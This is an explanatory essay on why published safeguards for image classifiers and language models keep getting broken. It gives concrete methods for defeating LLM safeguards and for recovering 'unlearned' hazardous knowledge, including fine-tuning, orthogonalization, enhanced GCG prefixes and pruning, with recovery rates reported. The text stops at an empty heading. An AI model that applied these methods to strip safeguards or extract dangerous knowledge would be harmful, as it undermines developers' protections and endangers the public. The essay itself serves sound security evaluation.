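# How Safeguards for Language Models Repeated the History of Broken Adversarial Defenses, and How to Judge One Not Yet Broken

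## Background: how defenses against adversarial examples were published and then broken

A safeguard is any measure in a language model's training, weights, surrounding filters or output that its makers intend to withstand attempts to defeat it. Some safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or leave a faint statistical mark in its text so that a detector can recognise it later. Since 2023 researchers have published many safeguards with strong test results, and other researchers have then defeated a good number of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, alone defeated twelve.

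Safeguards for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "panda", were published and then broken earlier. Researchers in that field call these safeguards defenses. Three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, re-tested thirty-two defenses in total, and only two worked as originally claimed.

### Weights, gradients and access

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each piece of a word, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, using stored numbers called weights, and the last layer outputs a score for every possible answer. The numbers a middle layer produces for a given input are the network's representation of that input.

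A loss function measures how wrong a network's answer is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, to find which pixels to change, and in which direction, to make the answer worse.

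How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can inspect the internal representations and can compute any gradient. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between black-box attackers who see the model's scores and those who see only its final answer, which makes the attack harder. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it and can also fine-tune it.

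### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a wrong answer of their choosing. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In their best-known figure, the classifier labels a set of unrelated altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Even when noise roughly sixteen times stronger made handwritten digits almost unreadable, the classifier still got about half of them right. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks that the group had trained separately, some of them on different data.

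*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration of an adversarial example. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, kept only its sign, and moved each pixel value by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

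Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why such small changes are enough to fool a network. Suppose a network just multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$. Even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph 299 pixels on a side has about 268,000 of them. They argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

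### Ten detectors in 2017

Defenses followed quickly, and one of the first to look convincing was defensive distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities that an earlier network assigned to each category. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, then wrote three new attacks. They reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) that all three succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

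By 2017, a number of researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them, which seemed easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who is unaware of the detector runs a fixed attack, which is chosen in advance and not changed to suit the defense. An attacker who knows how the detector works can build an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that specific defense.

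Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added an extra category, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained the network to put attacked images there. Carlini and Wagner first ran a strong attack against the unprotected network, and the detector caught 98.5% of the resulting images. They then ran the same attack against the protected network, so the attack also had to avoid the "adversarial" category. It succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than against the unprotected network.

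Another detector, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, relied on a statistical difference between natural and attacked images of digits. The difference was real but was an artifact of the dataset. The digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so the border pixels of natural images are nearly always zero, and typical attacks change them. Carlini and Wagner could find no such difference in colour photographs, which have no blank frame.

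Five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Dropout randomization, which did best, is probably the most instructive case. It runs an input through the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the input if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They realized that their objective was badly suited to gradient search, rewrote it, and reached 98% success. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported, in good faith, that the defense withstood an adaptive attack. The rewritten attack still needed about five times the usual distortion on colour photographs, though people could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout randomization the only method they had not completely broken.

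### Obscured gradients

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives a thought experiment that helps explain why fixed attacks so often fail against defenses that turn out to be weak. A classifier assigns a picture a 99.9% probability of being an airplane and a 0.1% probability of being a cat. The attacker makes a tiny change, sees the cat probability rise slightly, and keeps changing the picture in that direction until the classifier labels it a cat.

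Now the defender makes the classifier report only its top answer, "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls at the starting picture with no direction to follow. A test of this attack would record a success rate near zero. But the classifier still gives the label "cat" to every picture that got it before. One other way to find those pictures is to train a smooth imitation of the classifier, attack the imitation, and try the resulting pictures on the original.

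A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. It examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obscured, or "obfuscated", gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model set out in each defense's own paper. A threat model defines what attackers can see and change, what resources they can use, and what counts as success.

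The seven obscured their gradients in different ways, which have since become textbook material in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023):

- **Shattered gradients.** The defense includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding pixel values. These steps usually leave the picture almost unchanged, so the attacker runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if the step were absent, or with a smooth stand-in for it.
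- **Random gradients.** The defense alters each picture at random before classifying it, so a single gradient reflects a single roll of the dice. The attacker averages over many rolls. Cihang Xie and colleagues, who resized and padded images at random, had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging took their classifier's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero.
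- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense passes the picture through a network again and again to clean it, and over so many steps the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker replaces the whole cleaning process with an approximation that has a well-behaved gradient.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that a reader can look for in a paper's own results. An attacker with less information should never do better than one with more. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. An attacker with no limit on distortion should always succeed, since any picture can be changed into any other. The published results for thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, showed such a symptom. A black-box attack lowered its accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

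### Thirteen more, with adaptive tests

Researchers followed much of this advice. The share of defense papers that included at least one adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Newer defenses were still broken, so the lack of adaptive tests had not been the only problem.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from the main conferences and circumvented all of them. They picked each defense because it illustrated a distinct idea, and they published every evaluation they started, so the result does not come from leaving out defenses they failed to break. The attacks reduced most of the thirteen to the accuracy of a baseline model. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply.

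Almost all of the thirteen papers had reported their own adaptive attacks, but the authors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to theirs. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

Their first case, k-Winners-Take-All, is a good test of the 2018 diagnosis because its designers obscured the gradient on purpose. The defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to a picture alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its slope at any one point doesn't help an attacker. Combined with training on attacked images, the defense had a claimed accuracy under attack of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope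 over thousands of slightly altered copies of each picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

### The pattern, and what would break it

Papers on image classifiers usually report the accuracy that remains under attack, and papers on language models usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they want. High remaining accuracy corresponds to a low success rate. With that translation, most of these cases passed through four stages that an outsider can observe:

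1. The authors test the defense against fixed attacks, or weakly adapted ones, and find a success rate near zero, or at least far below that for an undefended model.
2. They claim robustness on that evidence.
3. Someone designs an adaptive attack that stays within the claimed threat model.
4. The success rate rises to roughly what it would be with no defense at all.

An exception is a defense that has passed through the third stage without reaching the fourth. Skilled outsiders have attacked it with full knowledge of how it works and time to move past their first failed ideas, and the defended model still does clearly better than an undefended one. A defense that no outsider has attacked is at stage two, however good its numbers. Some defenses fall in between. Dropout randomization made attacks harder without stopping them, and Defense-GAN, the partly defeated defense of 2018, limited the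 attack to a 45% success rate. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR defenses with mathematical proofs, so their tally doesn't cover defenses of that kind.

### Adversarial training

The two defenses whose claims held in 2018 both used adversarial training, which means attacking the network, adding the attacked pictures to the training data with their correct labels, and repeating. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 with their one-step gradient method, and the error rate on such attacks dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network can learn to resist the one-step attack and little else. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness to many-step attacks.

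Their remedy was to write the attacker into the definition of training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, the group repeatedly ran a many-step attack against the current network throughout training, then trained the network on the altered pictures the attack had found. Weaknesses that gradient search could find therefore became training data before anyone outside the group tested the network.

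All this depends on the inner attack coming close to the true worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that a gradient-based attacker would not find a much worse input.

The resulting accuracy was modest. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. When each colour value could be changed by up to 8 steps out of 255, the network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate this claim, and measured 47% in their own tests. The other defense whose claim held up was a variant by Taesik Na and colleagues, who had claimed only 16% accuracy against changes half as large.

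The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. "Thermometer Encoding" claimed 80% accuracy under attack for a model that was also adversarially trained, but against a comparatively weak attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what Mądry's method achieves without the encoding. In early 2017, before Mądry's method was published, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the existing versions of adversarial training hid gradients more than they fixed mistakes.

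Even this success is narrow, because training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds of change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe robustness to small image perturbations as still "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. The recipe is harder to write down for language models. Someone attacking an image classifier can change the pixels only within a set limit and wants a wrong label, so $S$ and $L$ are easy to specify. Someone attacking a language model can type anything, and what counts as a harmful answer is partly a matter of judgement. If the weights are public, the attacker can also fine-tune the model. Nobody counted fine-tuning as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone able to retrain one could trivially ruin its accuracy. But fine-tuning is a useful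 attack on a language model, because someone who wants dangerous information from it does not mind damaging the rest of the model.

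## Establishing what a safeguard claims and what would count as breaking it

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal and permitted changes as a formula, so anyone could check whether an attack on their image classifier followed the rules. Makers of language-model safeguards usually state the rules in words, often scattered across an abstract, a methods section and a list of limitations. A reader who wants to judge such a safeguard first has to combine them into one claim that an experiment could disprove.

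### A claim in four parts

Ratings for safes are a useful model for stating what a safeguard claims. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker who has 15 minutes and a limited set of common burglary tools. A burglar who opens the safe in ten minutes with one of those tools has shown the rating to be wrong, but one who takes an hour to cut it open has not.

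A testable claim about a language model spells out its threat model in four parts:

- Attacker access ranges from black-box to white-box, and includes knowledge of how the safeguard works.
- Permitted changes are what the attacker may alter, such as the prompt, the vectors inside the model or the weights, and by which methods.
- The budget is what the attacker can spend in training steps, examples, computing time and attempts.
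- The success criterion is the measured result that counts as a win for the attacker.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that the first three parts allow, and let $A(M)$ be what attack $A$ gets out of the safeguarded model $M$. The claim is then:

$$\text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}, \quad A(M) \text{ does not meet the success criterion}$$

A single counterexample refutes a claim of this form, however good the average result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a method meant to keep dangerous knowledge suppressed even after an attacker fine-tunes the model. The paper tests TAR against 28 attacks and reports the mean in its main results. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the biology tests were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA,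 a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Both groups found that LoRA gets past TAR, but the two LoRA attacks count for only a fourteenth of the average. The TAR paper's abstract says that adversaries cannot remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps, with no exception for LoRA.

The attacker's budget should include the number of attempts, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. When Qi and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, the results varied widely. Running each attack once is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand an attacker who can run it five times.

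### Harmful and still useful

The success criterion is the easiest part to get wrong. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning and proposed a joint criterion. An attack succeeds only if

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_h \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_{\text{atk}}$ stands for the weights after the attack. The harmful-behaviour loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is low when the model readily produces what the safeguard should suppress. The capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when the model is coherent and useful on ordinary tasks. The thresholds $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$ set how low each loss must be.

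Measuring harmfulness alone can mislead an evaluator. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reports a control experiment in which an untrained network with random weights was fine-tuned on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. An automatic classifier then gave its output harmfulness scores of 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a real chat model after the same training. The random network had only learned to mimic harmful text and was of no use to anyone.

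Measuring harm alone also misjudges "self-destruction" defenses, which let an attacker make the model harmful but try to ruin its other abilities in the process. Three of the fifteen work this way. One of them, CTRAP, aims to make the attacked model answer ordinary requests by repeating a fixed error token. A harm-only test would count CTRAP as broken even when it had worked as intended.

Capability alone is no better as a measure, since a safeguarded model that nobody has attacked would usually pass. But an evaluator still needs to check capability before the attack as well as after it. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a defender could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, though the model would then be useless. If a safeguard has already pushed $\mathcal{L}_c$ above its threshold, an attack can "fail" under the joint criterion just because it did not repair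 the damage. In a milder case, Zloczower and colleagues' attack raised one defended model's average score on four ordinary benchmarks by 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1, which suggests that the model had lost much of its ability before the attack.

The joint criterion also changes how an evaluator should design the attack. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original tests of all fifteen defenses used attackers who trained only to lower $\mathcal{L}_h$. A real attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful, and can train for both by minimizing $\mathcal{L}_h + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\lambda$ weights usefulness. When the researchers attacked six of the defenses this way, harmful behaviour rose in every model.

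Rosati and colleagues let the defender choose the threshold for harm, and the defender has an interest in setting it high. Multiple-choice tests at least provide two reference points, the score from guessing and the model's score before the safeguard is applied. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, uses 3,668 four-option questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing yields 25%, and Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before unlearning. If an attack raises a safeguarded version's biology score from 25% to 45%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the safeguard is broken, so the evaluator should decide what score counts as a break before running the attack.

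### Five claims side by side

The table below sets out the claims for five safeguards, which work as follows:

- RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, disturbs the model's representations of hazardous text and tries to leave its other representations alone.
- RepNoise, the method of Rosati and colleagues, pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise.
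- TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail.
- Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, divert the model's representations when it starts to produce harmful output, so that it cannot carry on.
- The watermark of John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and nudges the model towards green words. A detector that knows the lists checks whether a text has more green words than chance would produce.

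The last column shows whether each later attack stayed within the stated limits. The attacks on RMU are from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

| Safeguard | Attacker access | Permitted changes | Budget | The attacker wins if | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Black-box: answers and scores from a provider's interface | Prompts | None given | The model answers hazardous-knowledge questions correctly | Outside: white-box attacks by Łucki and colleagues |
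| RepNoise | Weights | Fine-tuning on harmful examples similar to the defender's own | Up to 10,000 examples, within a range of learning rates | Harmfulness passes a threshold that the defender sets | Inside: repeat runs by Qi and colleagues. Unclear: their fine-tuning on harmless examples |
| TAR | Weights | Fine-tuning, including LoRA; 28 test attacks | Up to 5,000 steps | The model regains the restricted knowledge | Inside: repeat runs and new settings by Qi and colleagues |
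| Circuit breakers | Up to white-box | Prompts, a forced opening to the answer, input embeddings, internal representations | No general limit | The model produces harmful content in a single-turn conversation | Inside: stronger embedding attacks. Outside: conversations over several turns |
| Green-list watermark | The text, but not the secret green list | Edits that leave a long enough stretch close to the model's own words | Set by how much of the text must survive | The detector no longer flags the text | Inside: light editing. Outside: rewriting throughout |

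The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Rosati and colleagues used three values in their main tests. They did not include this range in their formal threat model, but they warned that higher rates, more data, or harmful questions from an unfamiliar dataset can defeat RepNoise. An attack that relies on one of these weaknesses confirms a limitation they had already published. Qi and colleagues mostly avoided such attacks. They kept the original model, data and settings, and shuffled the order of the training examples.

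It is harder to say whether Qi and colleagues' test with 100 harmless examples falls within what RepNoise claims to stop. Rosati and colleagues define an attack as training on a harmful dataset, which would exclude this test. But they also reported that RepNoise can mitigate two earlier attacks that use harmless data, and the test reuses one of them, so they can hardly object that it is outside their claim.

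Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks, but they present it as resistant to fine-tuning for thousands of steps, so a fine-tuning attack outside those 28 can still count against that claim. One of the new attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps and differed from an original test only in how the learning rate rose and fell. Pruning, which deletes selected weights or neurons, is outside the scope of both TAR and RepNoise.

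Circuit breakers come with the broadest claim of the five. Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" and report resistance to attacks not used in training. One of these is an embedding attack, in which the attacker adjusts the continuous vectors fed into the model instead of choosing words. They describe this as an unrealistically strong threat model, since someone typing into a chat window cannot do it. But they also use the result as evidence of robustness, so a better embedding attack is a fair test of their claim. They say the claim covers only single-turn conversations and content that a model should never produce for anyone.

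The watermark's entry follows from how the detector works. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that detection needs a long enough stretch of text that is close to what the watermarked model wrote. The joint criterion also applies here, with text quality in place of capability. Anyone can remove a watermark by deleting the text, so a removal should count only if the result still has the content the attacker needs.

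### Attacks from outside the scope

Researchers disagree about what an attack proves when it goes beyond a defense's stated limits. One view is that a defense should be judged by the claims made for it. Li and colleagues say that RMU does not stop someone from relearning hazardous information in an open model, so showing that fine-tuning brings the information back does not contradict their claim. Every safeguard needs some limit on the attacks it covers. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the computing power used in the original training, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Even Qi and colleagues, who criticize RepNoise and TAR, argue that a defense against a weaker attacker can still be useful, as long as its developers specify that attacker.

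Critics reply that a narrow claim may be true and still leave people who rely on an open-weight model exposed. Attackers are not limited to fine-tuning, and the developer can no longer monitor use or filter requests.

Łucki and colleagues add a scientific reason for testing a defense outside its threat model. They acknowledge that RMU assumes black-box access, but they wanted to know whether the knowledge was still in the weights, and white-box tests are a much better way to check. Most of their methods don't change the weights, so any knowledge those methods recover must already have been there. When they fine-tuned the model, they mainly used a few examples or unrelated text, which could teach it little about dangerous biology. Their attacks recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had supposedly removed.

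This finding is more relevant to RMU's original claims than the difference in access suggests. Li and colleagues also wrote that their method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Their evidence was that linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's representations, did only slightly better than guessing. Probing needs white-box access, so they had already gone beyond the black-box setting, and further white-box tests are a fair way to check their claim that the information is not merely hidden.

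The finding also weakens Li and colleagues' argument for black-box safety. They reason that an attacker gains nothing by tricking an unlearned model into cooperating, because the model lacks the knowledge. If the model still has the knowledge, unlearning keeps it from users of the interface only until somebody finds a prompt that retrieves it. That protection is weaker, though it could still last for some time.

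A white-box test can be useful for diagnosis even if it is not a realistic attack. Łucki and colleagues assume access to the original model from before unlearning, or to an equivalent, but an attacker who had the original could simply question it directly. They also built a version of their main method that does not need the original model, which makes the practical threat more credible.

Both sides have a point, so it makes sense to count a safeguard as broken if it is shown to fail within the threat model its makers claimed or one its users face. By this standard, the white-box attacks on RMU break it for a company that publishes its model's weights. If the company instead keeps the model behind an interface, the attacks are a warning that a future prompt might reach the same knowledge.

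## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. The surest way is to train a new model without the unwanted material, but this usually costs too much for a large model. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model using a forget set of text that represents what they want to remove and a retain set that represents what they want to keep.

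An unlearned model may fail an exam on the unwanted subject because the knowledge is no longer in its weights, or because it is still there but something stops the model from using it. The exam score can be the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who removes what is blocking the knowledge gets it back.

### How RMU and NPO change a model

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's internal representations. Its loss, which Łucki and colleagues set out in full, comes to

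$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in D_f}\lVert h(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{t \in D_r}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is a token (a word or piece of a word), $h(t)$ is the model's representation of it at a chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's. Each mean averages over the tokens in a text and then over the texts. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is fixed noise, and $c$ sets its size. The first half of the loss pushes the representations of forget-set text ($D_f$) towards this single noise vector. The second half, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes any change to the representations of retain-set text ($D_r$).

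This loss doesn't reward the model for losing a fact. The model must still recognize the hazardous subject so that it can produce noise only there. Łucki and colleagues found that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, a model trained with RMU distorts the representations of all later tokens and writes gibberish.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, works on the model's answers. It grew out of gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse: it adjusts the weights to make the forget-set answers less likely. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimizes the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. That quantity has no lower limit, so the push never fades, and the model soon writes nonsense on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced it with

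$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer is a hundred times less likely than before, the multiplier is about 0.02 and that example has almost stopped pulling on the weights. On TOFU, a benchmark made of biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the data. Earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

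### Why RMU looked secure

Li and colleagues wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge that wouldn't teach people how to cause harm, so their WMDP questions cover knowledge one step away from the dangerous details, such as the research that precedes them or the components they require. The evaluator counts the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a written refusal doesn't lower the score. To check whether the public questions were a fair substitute for more dangerous ones, the group withheld 122 biology questions that experts had flagged as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

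An early form of RMU, called CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above guessing. The model's score on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge CUT was meant to remove.

Li and colleagues also attacked the method with GCG, an automated search that uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model comply. They tried one biology question and one cybersecurity question on Yi-34B, a larger model. GCG got the answers out of the original model in under 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours, the unlearned model was still producing gibberish.

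This was a fixed attack, tested on only two questions. GCG was also a poor match for the method. Łucki and colleagues warn that standard GCG fails easily when a model adds noise to its own representations, so its failure here is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The failure closely resembles those caused by obfuscated gradients in 2018.

### Five ways to get the knowledge back

Łucki and colleagues compared three altered copies of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions in their tests. The first copy was the public RMU release. They made the second with NPO, adding a retain term because plain NPO ruined the model. They trained the third to refuse questions on the same subjects, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model to prefer one answer over another. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so the DPO copy shows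 how much an attacker recovers when the knowledge is still there.

They tried five recovery methods:

- Fine-tuning used between five and 1,000 examples. When the aim is to see whether removed knowledge returns, researchers call this relearning.
- Orthogonalization compares the representations of the original and altered models on hazardous prompts, finds the average difference at each layer, and removes that direction while the model runs.
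- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to its middle layers, in case an answer forms there and a later layer suppresses it.
- Enhanced GCG searches for text to put before the question instead of after it, since RMU's noise starts as soon as the hazardous subject appears.
- Pruning deletes the weights that seem responsible for the lost score, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the total.

A raw score after an attack is hard to interpret, because the three copies start from different places. A recovered share puts them on one scale:

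$$R = \frac{\text{attacked} - \text{unlearned}}{\text{original} - \text{unlearned}}$$

The recovered share is 0 if the attack recovers nothing and 1 if it restores the original score. After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, RMU's recovered share is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 94%. The table gives each biology score with the recovered share in brackets.

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
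|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| Orthogonalization | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Logit lens | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

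With 1,273 questions, chance alone can move a score by two or three points, so 94% and 101% both indicate roughly full recovery. Every method except the logit lens recovered more knowledge after RMU than after refusal training. That exception probably explains why Li and colleagues' linear probes found so little. RMU adds its noise in early layers, so a tool that reads later layers picks up mostly noise. An evaluator with only probes and the logit lens would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

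Orthogonalization gives the clearest evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge, because it teaches the model no biology and changes no weights. The 101% recovery required access to the original model. With only the unlearned model, the researchers still reached 54.6% accuracy, recovering 72% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

NPO held up better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also lowered the MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. That damage can't fully explain NPO's resistance, since the DPO copy's score fell further, to 49.7%, yet more of its hazardous knowledge could be recovered. But fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three copies.

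Some of the prefixes that raised RMU's multiple-choice score the most left the model unable to hold a sensible conversation. A recovered score is therefore good evidence of what the weights contain, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the model.

### A stricter test of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Now imagine that the true year, and so the training data, had been 1949. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should contain no trace of which year it was. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process, full removal means

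$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the held-out ones, so if the model gets those right, they were still in its weights after unlearning.

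The pair tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy. This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's, after both had the same retraining. It counts correct guesses and is not the recovered share defined above. If the original scored 65% on four-option questions, an 88% ratio would mean a score of about 57%. Measured from the guessing level of 25%, that is still about 80% of the original's knowledge.

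Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays held out of the retraining, so the retraining itself taught very little. In the second, they built a model that they knew had hidden knowledge. They trained the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it scored 98%, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The score fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

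Benchmarks that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may make an unlearning method look better than it would on facts a model learned in its original training. When the researchers added the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery ratios below 35%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove.

### When fast relearning is evidence

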